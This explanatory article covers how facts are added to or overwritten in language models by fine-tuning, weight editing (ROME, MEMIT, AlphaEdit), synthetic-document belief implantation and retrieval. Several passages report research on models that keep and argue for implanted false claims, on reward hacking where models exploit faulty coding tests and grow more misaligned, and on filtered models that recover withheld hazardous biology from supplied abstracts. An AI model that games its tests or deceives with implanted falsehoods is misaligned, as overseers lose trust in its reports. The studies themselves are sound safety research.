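Researchers taught a model the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena," made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. The model learned both sets completely. With a million realistic names, its accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points, but with codes it never fell by more than 4. This is evidence against the common explanation that fine-tuning teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows, because that habit should have caused as much harm with the codes.

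Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the new facts interfere with old facts about similar names. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, a model may start to place Milan there too. Their evidence comes from places whose names were partly realistic and partly code. The model forgot more when its internal representation of a name was closer to those of real cities. The experiment covers only one kind of fact, but it fits the main result well.

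Their remedy, self-distillation, keeps a frozen copy of the model from early in fine-tuning and penalizes the new model for giving different probabilities:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{loss on the training text} + \lambda \times \text{difference from the copy}$$

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, accuracy on known facts dropped by only about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. LoRA protected known facts less well. At every rank tested, its final accuracy on them stayed close to that of full fine-tuning. LoRA and several other methods scored 78–84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation. Evidently, training only a few weights can still disturb a lot of existing knowledge.

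One event involves far fewer facts than these experiments did, so adding it should do much less harm. The problem is more serious for a developer who updates the same model with thousands of news reports.

### Forgetting and old data

Training on new text can also weaken abilities largely unrelated to the new facts. Park and colleagues found that some models, as they learned a news item, became worse at using it when it appeared in the prompt. Longer training often reversed this, but a developer who tests only recall would miss the problem.

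The usual precaution is *replay*, which mixes some of the old training text, or similar text, with the new. Each update then has to teach the model about the event while preserving its predictions on ordinary text. Han and colleagues used web text for 10% of their mixture, and Yang and colleagues added text from a general corpus. Lee and colleagues filled the rest of each batch with OLMo-2's original pretraining data.

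Replay only partly protects the facts a model already knows. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), fine-tuning a model on facts about new people quickly damaged its knowledge of people from pretraining, before it had learned much about the new ones. Replaying facts about the earlier people reduced the damage but did not prevent it. Replaying general web text may protect specific facts even less, since any particular fact will seldom appear in the sample.

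The model can also forget the new event if someone fine-tunes it again. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of forgetting in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, using models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they pretrained the smaller model on general web text, then trained it on documents about music, and finally on chemistry. For some versions, they included some of the music documents in the pretraining data. All the versions predicted music text about equally well after the music stage, but those with early exposure had forgotten less of it after the chemistry stage.

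Moving some of the music text into pretraining improved what the model retained at the end even when Feng and colleagues kept the total amount of music text the same, so the benefit did not come only from training on more of it. However, performance immediately after the music stage was worse. Replay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, also helped when used in the music stage.

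These experiments measured how well models predicted text on a whole subject, so they don't show how long a single fact would last. But they suggest that knowledge added only at the end of training is easier to lose. The developer of a finished model can't add the Brenner report to its pretraining, so they should test the model on it again after every later round of fine-tuning.

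## Overwriting facts a model already holds

Odile Brenner's prize is new, so a developer teaching a model that she won it has no earlier answer to replace. Suppose the developer instead wants an ordinary model to answer that Alf Landon won the 1936 election. Many documents in its training data say that Roosevelt won, and many others describe later history that doesn't fit a Landon victory. The developer has to overcome the model's tendency to give the old answer, which can be strong, as Marosi and Antal's scrambled capitals show. The developer then has to deal with everything that depended on the old answer.

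Developers usually replace a fact because the model has it wrong or because it has changed, as when a footballer moves to another club. Researchers often use false claims instead, because a model that starts to state one almost certainly learned it from the experiment.

### Computing an edit

Knowledge editing is a direct, computed change to a few weights that is meant to alter one fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues developed the classic method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), after looking for where a model retrieves facts (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022).

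"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" describes an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal activity as it predicted "Seattle." They then ran the same prompt with random noise added to the tokens of the subject, "The Space Needle," which usually made the model answer incorrectly. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored the original activity at one token in one layer, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back.

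Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered that probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activity at the last token of the subject in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only a feed-forward layer's contribution at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name.

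ROME changes one matrix, *W*, in one of these layers and treats it as a lookup table. The vector that enters *W* is the key, which identifies the subject. The vector that comes out is the value, which carries stored information about it. An edit takes three steps:

1. Compute a key *k* for the subject. The program runs the model on the subject's name after 50 short pieces of random text and averages the vectors that enter *W* at the last token of the name.
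2. Compute a value *v* for the new answer. The program searches for an output vector that makes the model predict this answer while barely changing how it continues "The Space Needle is a."
3. Change *W* so that *k* produces *v*:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

*Wk* is the layer's current output for the subject, so *v* − *Wk* is the correction needed. The rest of the fraction sets the share of this correction that any incoming key receives. For *k* itself the share is 1, so the new output is *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*), which is *v*.

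The matrix *C* is there to protect other facts. It is the covariance of the keys that the layer receives from ordinary text, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia. Its inverse makes the update depend mainly on what is unusual about the subject's key. Suppose keys had only two numbers, and *C* had 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because the first number is usually much larger than the second. If *k* is (1, 1), then *C*⁻¹*k* is (0.01, 1). Another subject with the key (1, 0) would receive 0.01/1.01, or about 1%, of the correction. Without *C*, it would receive 50%.

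The whole change is one column multiplied by one row, like a rank-1 LoRA adapter. This leaves a recognizable pattern in the weights, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how to use that pattern to find the edited layer and the kind of fact that changed.

On a standard set of questions, GPT-2 XL gave the target answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% afterward. But the key comes from the subject alone, so an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris doesn't directly affect a question that starts from Paris and asks for its landmarks. Fine-tuning has a similar limitation, known as the reversal curse.

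ROME also handles only one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, computes the change needed for each of many facts and combines these changes into a single update.

### Facts that depend on the old answer

If Lionel Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, his league and country of residence probably change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such consequences ripple effects. They tested for these effects with thousands of edits, each paired with related questions. They counted only successful edits, and only questions that relied on facts the model already held, so gaps in the model's prior knowledge can't explain wrong answers.

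The table illustrates four kinds of question with an edit that gave the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. It also gives GPT-2 XL's accuracy on each kind after editing. MEND, the third method, uses a second network trained to turn an ordinary training update into a local edit.

| What the question tests | Example | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A logical consequence | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | 26.5% | 29.0% | 39.1% |
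| A further fact about the new answer | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 37.9% | 35.3% | 17.0% |
| The subject under a description | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 37.7% | 39.1% | 13.6% |
| A fact that should stay the same | Who is Prince's mother? | 37.6% | 39.1% | 34.4% |

The last row is the worst result, because the model had answered all those questions correctly before the edit. It got roughly six in ten of them wrong afterward, although the new sibling should not have changed any of the answers. Evidently the edits changed much more of what the model knew about a subject than the one intended fact.

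Models got fewer of an edit's consequences right when the subject was famous. After edits with ROME, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J got 53.8% of logical consequences right for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest the reason is that more facts depend on each fact about a popular subject. The Landon edit would presumably be hard for the same reason.

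When ROME edits to a LLaMA model failed to carry over to related facts, the model gave the old answer in only 20.5% of 200 cases. In 45%, it avoided answering, for instance by writing "unknown," and in the rest it gave a wrong answer or unrelated text. Larger models handled these ripple effects better, and all the models in the study are now old. Still, stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the weights.

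### Why edits looked better than they were

Cohen and colleagues set aside failed edits, which were few in most earlier studies. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that failures were actually common and that the usual tests hid them. Those tests gave success rates of about 96%, but when a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had to answer freely, six editing methods corrected an average of only 38.5% of the questions it had previously got wrong.

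The usual tests use teacher forcing, in which the program supplies the correct earlier tokens whatever the model predicted. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model starts with "Albert," the program replaces that with "Wilhelm" and gives the model credit if it then predicts "Conrad." The program also cuts off the answer at the correct length.

Yang, Sun and colleagues removed these advantages one after another in tests of Llama 3 8B on 3,000 questions. Each row below includes the changes from the rows above it. WISE is a newer method that stores edits in an added memory module.

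| Change to the test | ROME | WISE |
|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5% | 90.8% |
| Add task instructions to the prompt | 93.0% | 83.8% |
| Let the model continue from its own tokens | 85.1% | 59.2% |
| Have another model judge the whole answer, instead of counting matching tokens | 78.3% | 48.2% |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 55.6% | 10.8% |

The largest drop came from letting the model decide when to stop. Some edited models gave the right answer and then kept repeating it, or added something false, such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd." A user would rightly count this as a failure, but the new fact was in the weights, so the lowest scores probably understate how often the edit itself worked.

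The edits tested with those questions corrected mistakes, while the CounterFact test set replaces true facts with false ones, which is closer to the Landon case. When the Llama 2 model answered freely, ROME's edits succeeded 83.6% of the time on the wording used for the edit but only 42.0% on a paraphrase. A developer who checked only the original wording would greatly overestimate how often the old fact was gone.

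### Many edits in a row

Keeping a model up to date requires repeated edits. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, ROME's success rate on free-form answers was 0.1% in each of three models, and MEMIT's was at most 0.2%. The models had also lost almost all the unrelated knowledge in the test. An ordinary fine-tuning method reached 23–53% but also destroyed most of the unrelated knowledge. GRACE, which keeps its edits in a separate module, preserved all of that knowledge but got only about 2% of the edited facts right.

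Yang, Sun and colleagues also compared batch sizes in Llama 3 8B, the model in which fine-tuning had scored only 23%. MEMIT worked best when it made all the edits in one batch, though no method reached 30% for 1,000 edits at any batch size. When MEMIT received 100 facts in five batches, its success on the first batch started high but fell sharply as later batches arrived, probably because each update slightly disturbs other keys and the disturbances add up.

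Newer methods try to prevent this. AlphaEdit, a 2025 method, restricts each change Δ to the null space of the keys it is meant to protect. If the columns of a matrix *K* are those keys, this means that

$$\Delta K = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad (W + \Delta)K = WK$$

and the layer's outputs for them stay the same. Ordinary text produces far more keys than a layer has dimensions, so in practice the condition can hold only approximately.

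*LOKI* (2026) uses a similar constraint for long series of edits and aims to avoid stored memory and added weights. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, blame earlier failures partly on overfitting to the prompt used for the edit. They replay earlier edits and train the model on which freely written answers to prefer, and they report that edited facts then carry over much better to other prompts. LightEdit, the method in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), selects the stored edit relevant to each question, so it is partly a form of retrieval.

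### Training on documents from a false world

A developer can train the model on thousands of documents that treat the new claim as true, instead of computing a change to a matrix. Researchers call this synthetic document fine-tuning. It works much like training on generated documents about a real new event, except that these documents contradict something the model has already learned.

In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, an Anthropic study, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) began with a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then wrote many kinds of document from this description and revised them for realism and consistency. For the 1936 election, the description could cover Landon's inauguration and what Roosevelt did next. A model trained on the documents would then learn some of the ripple effects that a ROME edit does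 not specify.

Researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on 40,000 documents per claim. Some claims concerned recent events, for example that a judge had upheld Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package from Tesla, when she had struck it down. Others were absurd, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The researchers loosely define "belief" as behavior that fits a claim in a wide range of contexts. By that standard, the model came to believe all but the most implausible claims.

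Training on the gravity claim was only partly successful. The documents changed which law Haiku used by default, but the model could still recognize the true one. After training, it used the cubic law to solve a physics problem. When the researchers described both laws and asked which was more likely to be true, it correctly chose the square law.

Wang and colleagues also propose using the method for unlearning hazardous knowledge. They trained models on false information about hazardous topics, and the models almost always gave it instead of the truth, even when prompts were designed to get around safeguards. If the true information survives, as it did for gravity, a different kind of question might still bring it out.

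### Testing how deep the change goes

A model can repeat a claim without using it for anything else. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether implanted claims affect related answers, hold up when challenged, and look like ordinary knowledge inside the model. They compared synthetic documents with AlphaEdit and a persuasive prompt as ways to implant 24 false claims. In most tests, they implanted one claim at a time in Llama 3.3 70B.

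In the first group of tests, the researchers never asked about the false claim directly. For the claim that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The budget depends on the claim through several steps, since hotter ovens might wear out sooner. Models trained on synthetic documents usually gave answers consistent with the false claim, unless the claim was very implausible.

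AlphaEdit did poorly on these tests, often implanting one consequence of a claim without the others. The comparison was hard for it because the method is designed for isolated facts, and the researchers had to break each detailed description into single-sentence edits. The result is still relevant because real events also consist of many connected facts.

The second group of tests pressures the model to abandon the claim. In one, the researchers told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a text based on the claim. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns, pointing out contradictions. The document-trained models mostly kept to their claims and sometimes tried to persuade Claude, citing details from the invented world. Models given the claim only in a prompt often abandoned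 it.

Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length before answering, and prompted it to look for contradictions with its other knowledge. Extending its reasoning to as many as about 1,200 tokens did not consistently weaken the claims, whichever method they used. In one case, the model's reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still settled on 450°F. Beyond about 1,200 tokens, the model only repeated itself, so the results may not apply to a model that makes better use of long reasoning.

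### Plausible and implausible claims

Slocum and colleagues sorted the claims by how much they conflicted with what the model already knew. They also trained a classifier on a smaller model's internal activity to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, and tested it on subjects it had not been trained on.

| Kind of claim | Example | Under challenge | Could the classifier detect it? |
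|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually holds | No |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually holds | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually holds | Yes |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often fails | Yes |

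The first row barely counts as overwriting, because the model had no earlier answer. The researchers also picked surprising real events, so the untrained model already rated many of the false versions more plausible than the true ones. The second row is better evidence that documents can replace a fact, at least when relatively little text supports that fact.

A classifier's success doesn't prove that the model represents a claim as false. Slocum and colleagues found that their classifier responded partly to how ordinary a statement seemed. Synthetic documents contain more words about surprise than normal web text, which could have helped the classifier identify the claims.

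Under this scheme, the claim that Landon won would probably count as an obvious falsehood, because it contradicts basic history. A claim that he also carried New Hampshire would be much easier to implant, because few other facts depend on it and the training text probably mentions the true result there far less often than the national result.

### Side effects and later training

*Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, a May 2026 post by researchers at Apollo Research, describes a problem that Slocum and colleagues' tests didn't reveal. Apollo's models could recall an implanted fact when asked about it directly but often ignored it during a task. Making the documents resemble the task helped. For a test on rewriting TypeScript code, for example, a document about what European regulators require in TypeScript services would work better than one about regulators' general preferences.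 The training also reduced general ability, and 2–10% of answers from one model, gpt-oss-120b, ended in gibberish.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that models trained on documents about a single false claim became worse at distinguishing real things from fictional ones, including invented places that no model could have read about. The models showed no measurable loss on three general exams.

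They also tried to avoid training a new model for every claim. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false claims, each document preceded by its claim in a special field of the prompt, and then put new claims in that field. On simple questions, the share of answers that followed the claim without attributing it to the prompt rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. But when a user twice insisted that the claim was wrong, this model abandoned the claim more often than models trained on documents about that claim alone.

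*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that overwriting facts is harder than adding them. It examines reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Models that learn to reward hack can start to behave badly in unrelated situations, apparently because they already associate reward hacking with misconduct. Jose and Stastny tried to break this association by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws.

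The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after further training taught it to exploit faulty coding tests, it behaved worse in other situations than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models. In another experiment, the documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views that the model had not previously associated with it. That link did carry over, and models that learned to exploit the tests also adopted the views.

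The replaced association was a value judgment, so the same might not happen with a false election result. But the model had passed the same kinds of tests that Slocum and colleagues used, including indirect questions and debate, and those tests did not reveal how it would respond to later training.

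## Supplying missing facts by retrieval

The methods described so far for adding or replacing facts all change a model's weights. Retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, leaves them unchanged. If a user asks who won the first Tarnholt Prize, for example, software can find the report on Odile Brenner and place it above the question. The procedure is the same whether a fact is missing because it is too recent or because a filter removed it.

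### From a question to an answer

The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who connected a language model with 400 million parameters to a copy of Wikipedia. Their system worked in five steps:

1. Split the documents. Software cut Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words each.
2. Turn each passage into a vector. A small language model called an encoder gave each passage a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects got similar lists. The collection of these vectors is the index.
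3. Compare the passages with the question. A second encoder turned the question into a vector too. The score of a passage is the dot product of the two vectors, which means multiplying their matching numbers and adding up the results.
4. Put the best passages in front of the model. The system kept the few with the highest scores, typically five or ten, and joined each one to the question.
5. Answer. The model computed the probability of an answer given each passage, and the system combined these probabilities.

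The last step uses a weighted sum. If *x* is the question, *y* an answer and *z* a passage, then

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

The sum covers only the passages the system kept. The weight *p*(*z* | *x*) is proportional to *e* raised to the passage's score, so a slightly higher score can give a passage much more influence.

Suppose someone asks who won the 1936 election, and the system keeps two passages. Passage A reports Roosevelt's victory, and passage B describes the magazine poll that predicted a win for Landon. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but in this example the question's vector is (2, 1), A's is (3, 1) and B's is (2, 2). A scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, and B scores 2 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 6. The weights are *e*⁷/(*e*⁷ + *e*⁶), or about 0.73, for A and 0.27 for B.

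| | Weight | Probability of "Roosevelt" | Probability of "Landon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A (the result) | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Passage B (the poll) | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.75 | 0.18 |

The system answers "Roosevelt," but the poll has greatly lowered the probability it assigns to that answer. In a second version of the system, Lewis and colleagues applied the sum to each token of the answer separately, so different parts of an answer could draw on different passages.

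Most systems today omit the sum. They paste the best passages into one prompt, and the model produces a single answer from the whole text, as *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) describes. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) notes that the model writing the answer has also changed, from one with separate parts for reading and writing to the now standard kind that continues its prompt. A model can compare passages more easily when it has them all at once, but explicit weights no longer show how much each passage contributed.

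Comparing vectors is also not always the best way to search. Lewis and colleagues found that an older method, which scores passages by the words they share with the query, did best at finding evidence for short factual claims, probably because those claims depend mostly on names. For a question with a name as unusual as "Tarnholt," matching words might work better than comparing vectors. Many systems combine the two methods.

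### Changing the documents changes the answers

Lewis and colleagues showed that a developer can update such a system without retraining it. They listed 82 positions, such as president of Peru, whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They then asked the system who held each position, once with an index built from the 2016 version of Wikipedia and once with an index built from the 2018 version.

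| Index | Leaders in 2016 | Leaders in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| Wikipedia, December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The model's weights stayed the same throughout, so the difference must come from the documents. With the 2016 index, the system could identify almost none of the new leaders, and replacing the index corrected most of these failures. The two low figures differ, perhaps because articles from 2018 still mention former leaders, while articles from 2016 could rarely name future ones. Removing an event from a document store presents the same problem as removing it from a corpus, because later documents keep referring to it.

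### How current assistants search

Lewis and colleagues' system retrieved passages for every question. In current assistants, the model usually decides whether to search. Developers train it to write a search request in a fixed format when a question seems to need one. Software outside the model detects the request, sends the query to a search engine, and adds the results to the prompt, often as titles with short extracts. The model can then request the full text of a page, search again with different words, or answer.

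Systems for forecasting events follow a more rigid version of this procedure. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one design as the foundation for current systems. In that design, a model first writes several queries about the question. Software then searches the news with those queries and ranks the articles by usefulness, and the model answers from them.

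A model that decides for itself when to search may not search when it needs to. Asking for "the latest" prize winner obviously calls for a search, but any ordinary model can answer a question about the 1936 election from its weights. A model whose training data lacked that election might therefore give a fluent wrong answer without searching. The developer of a filtered model knows which subjects are missing and could have the software search automatically whenever a question involves them.

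### Reading about a filtered subject

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether documents can fill the gap their filter had left in the models' knowledge of biology. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of papers that had defined the filter's target. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. They then tested the models with and without the abstracts.

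The filtered model scored close to chance without the abstracts, but when given them it scored almost as well as the unfiltered model. EleutherAI's post on the study compares supplying the abstracts to retrieval that always finds the right page and returns nothing misleading or contradictory. So the results show that a filtered model can use text it is given about the withheld subject, but not that it could find the right papers or combine several of them into a plan.

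Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful text, had the opposite strength to filtering. Models with both safeguards failed to answer correctly even when given the abstract. But none of the models resisted when the researchers first fine-tuned them on the withheld biology and then supplied the abstracts. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering needs to be combined with other safeguards, an approach known as defense in depth.

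They also point out that when anyone can look up the harmful information, a model with a search tool may offer limited extra help, because a person could use the same tool directly. This is a fair point about a single fact, but it would be less reassuring for a model that can find and explain dozens of papers the person would not have understood.

The same result can be useful to a company that runs its model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the company could keep the withheld documents in a separate database and connect it only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. Everyone would use the same filtered model, so the company would only need to control access to the database. This control does not work if the model's weights are published, because anyone who downloads the model can attach documents to it.

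### The return of removed knowledge through the prompt

A year before those experiments, researchers at Google DeepMind had made the general argument that a prompt can give a model knowledge it has lost or never had. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) calls this "ununlearning" and gives the example of a developer who wants a model to know nothing about tigers. The model has learned that a cat is an animal with certain ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Even if the developer completely removes the model's knowledge of tigers, the model still needs to know about cats, size and stripes for other purposes. A user can therefore define a tiger in one sentence, and the model can reason about tigers again.

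Even perfect unlearning would not prevent this, because the definition also works on a model that never trained on tigers. Deleting the concepts used in the definition would prevent it, but then the model could no longer deal with zebras. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also filter a model's inputs and outputs. They don't expect these filters to catch everything, partly because the same words can be harmless in one context and harmful in another.

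*UnUnlearning* makes its argument without an experiment, but the results with the biology abstracts support it. The argument applies differently to events. The concept of a tiger combines things the model already knows, so a short definition restores all of it. Definitions can't restore the fact that Landon carried only Maine and Vermont, so the prompt has to state it. A gap about an event can therefore persist as long as no document stating the missing facts reaches the model. For a famous event, keeping such documents out would require cutting the model off from the web and stopping users from pasting in text.

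### Whether missing background makes a document less useful

A filtered model that lacks a particular fact may also lack the vocabulary and general knowledge that would help it understand a document on the subject. Gu, Jedidi and Lin's tests of the nanochat models provide one measure of how much this matters. They gave the models questions from SQuAD, a set of reading questions about Wikipedia articles, each with a passage containing the answer. They then compared questions whose answers appeared in the pretraining corpus with questions whose answers did not.

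A model with 2.2 billion parameters gave the exact answer to 72% of the first group and 61% of the second. When another language model judged the answers and accepted different wording, the figures were 78% and 74%. This smaller gap is probably fairer, because Gu and colleagues counted an answer as present in the corpus only if a search found its exact wording. Long or unusual answers would therefore have landed in the second group more often, and a model is less likely to reproduce those word for word.

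Some disadvantage remains on either measure, which fits the small difference between filtered and unfiltered models in the biology test. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a model may do best by combining information in the prompt with knowledge in its weights. The two-step question about Brenner's country of birth requires both, because the report doesn't say that Graz is in Austria. If a filter had also removed text about Austria's geography, the software would need to find a second document.

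Some evidence suggests that knowing less can even help a model answer from retrieved passages. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models pretrained to suppress the recall of facts from their weights. Given the same retrieved passages, these models answered better than standard ones, and the advantage was larger when the right passage was missing. This may be because a standard model makes up for a poor passage with facts it can only partly recall. These models differ from a filtered one because their training targeted factual recall in general, while a subject filter removes one field's vocabulary and explanations along with its facts.

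On this evidence, a model without the background can use a short, clear passage nearly as well as a model that has the background. All of these tests use brief questions, and most of the answers are stated in the text. Judging which of several technical papers is relevant would depend much more on background, so the gap might be wider.

### How small failures add up

An assistant has to get several things right in a row. Suppose a model searches in 90% of the cases that need it, finds the right page in 80% of those, and uses the page correctly in 90% of the cases where it has found it. Its overall rate of success is

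$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.648$$

or about 65%. Out of 1,000 questions, it fails to search for 100, misses the right page for 180 and misuses the page for 72. Searching again can help a lot. If a second search after every failed one also had an 80% chance of finding the page, 96% of searches would succeed in the end and the overall rate would rise to 78%. This requires the model to recognize that the first search failed, which may be hard if the results look relevant.

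These percentages are illustrative. The published measurements of each step come from different systems, so multiplying them would not give a real assistant's success rate. For the second step, Lewis and colleagues checked factual claims against Wikipedia and found that the top passage came from an article containing the evidence in 71% of cases, and at least one of the top ten did in 90%. Their retriever is long out of date, but the difference shows why systems put several passages in the prompt.

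Extra passages can reduce accuracy in the third step. When Gu and colleagues gave a 1.9-billion-parameter model only a passage containing the answer, it answered 49% of questions from Google searches correctly. Adding one irrelevant passage reduced this to 45%, and adding four reduced it to 38%. The model did worst when the useful passage was between irrelevant ones. With only an irrelevant passage, it scored 19%, lower than the 23% it scored with no passage at all. Much larger models are presumably less affected, but the developer still has to balance the risk of missing the right passage against the harm from including wrong ones.

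In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model uses pages about recent events it cannot have learned about in training. They gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its training cutoff. With no documents, its average Brier score was 0.244, about as bad as answering 50% every time. With two or three pages that revealed the answer, its score improved to 0.129.

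A model that used those pages perfectly would score close to zero. The median was 0.014, equivalent to giving the correct outcome a probability of about 88%, so the model did well on most questions. The average was much higher because the model failed badly on a minority of them. A model that was perfect on seven questions out of eight and completely wrong on the eighth would get about the same average. Some of these failures may come from mislabeled pages rather than from the forecaster, since gpt-oss-120b also labeled which pages revealed the answer, and its labels did not always match those of human annotators. Adding pages with strong but less direct clues improved the average to 0.108, perhaps because they kept the model from relying on a single misread sentence.

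Retrieval failures are likely to do more harm when the model's weights contain nothing on the subject. In Lewis and colleagues' tests, the system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, presumably often by drawing on its weights. A filtered model can't fall back on its weights in this way, and it is also less able to recognize a bad source. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) warns that a model given the wrong passage will faithfully quote it.

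### Retrieval against fine-tuning

Ovadia and colleagues compared retrieval with fine-tuning on events that happened after the training cutoffs of three models with 7 billion parameters each. They collected Wikipedia text about events in the United States from August to November 2023, and GPT-4 wrote 910 multiple-choice questions from it. They then gave each model access to the text through retrieval, fine-tuned it on the text, or fine-tuned it on the text with ten paraphrases of each passage.

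| Model | Neither | Retrieval | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with paraphrases | Paraphrases and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 87.5% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 58.5% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 87.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 82.6% |

Retrieval scored much higher than fine-tuning in every model. Fine-tuning on the original text barely helped two of them and made Llama 2 worse. Adding fine-tuning to retrieval also lowered the score each time, perhaps because the training had damaged the models' ability to use a passage they were given. Park and colleagues later saw this side effect in some of their own models.

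The test somewhat favored retrieval, because each question came from a single passage that was in the store. The fine-tuning was also weak by later standards. Han and colleagues' mixture of generated documents and questions teaches facts much better. With enough generated text, fine-tuning can probably match retrieval, but that is a lot of work for a handful of news reports.

More recent comparisons mostly agree. *How To Train Your World Model* (2026) reports wide agreement among researchers that retrieval adds knowledge more effectively, especially on less popular subjects, though neither method is better for every purpose. The advantage on obscure subjects is to be expected, because retrieval needs only one good document in its index, while training usually needs many.

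Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, compared retrieval and fine-tuning on cost as well as accuracy. They used BMW's car manuals and internal fault reports, most of which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Retrieval again gave more accurate answers than fine-tuning, and it let open models match the more expensive GPT-4o.

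Retrieval costs more per question than fine-tuning because the retrieved passages lengthen the prompt. For GPT-4o and the car manuals, the prices in the study imply about 0.46 cents per question with retrieval and 0.12 cents with a fine-tuned model, which also gives shorter answers. But the fine-tuned model costs about $13 to train and $1.70 an hour to host. If the developer retrains it every week, as Sturm and colleagues assume, fine-tuning is cheaper only above roughly 88,000 questions a week.

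These sums are tiny compared with the cost of a person's time, so Sturm and colleagues calculate the expected cost of getting a correct answer by any means:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{G + V + H(1-R)(1-S)}{1 - R(1-S)}$$

*G* is the cost of generating an answer, *V* the cost of having a person check it, *H* the cost of having a person find the answer instead, *S* the share of answers that are correct, and *R* the chance that the user tries again after a wrong one. The paper sets *V* at $0.10 and *H* at $1. If users never try again, *R* is 0 and the formula reduces to *G* + *V* + *H*(1 − *S*). A fine-tuned model that was right half the time would then cost about $0.60 per question, and a retrieval system that was right 80% of the time would cost about $0.30, even though each of its answers costs almost four times as much to generate.

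Those two accuracies are made up, but the study's results follow the same logic. Retrieval had the lowest total cost because its better answers saved human work. On the fault reports, an unmodified model was wrong so often that using it cost $1.43 per question, more than the $1 for a person working alone.

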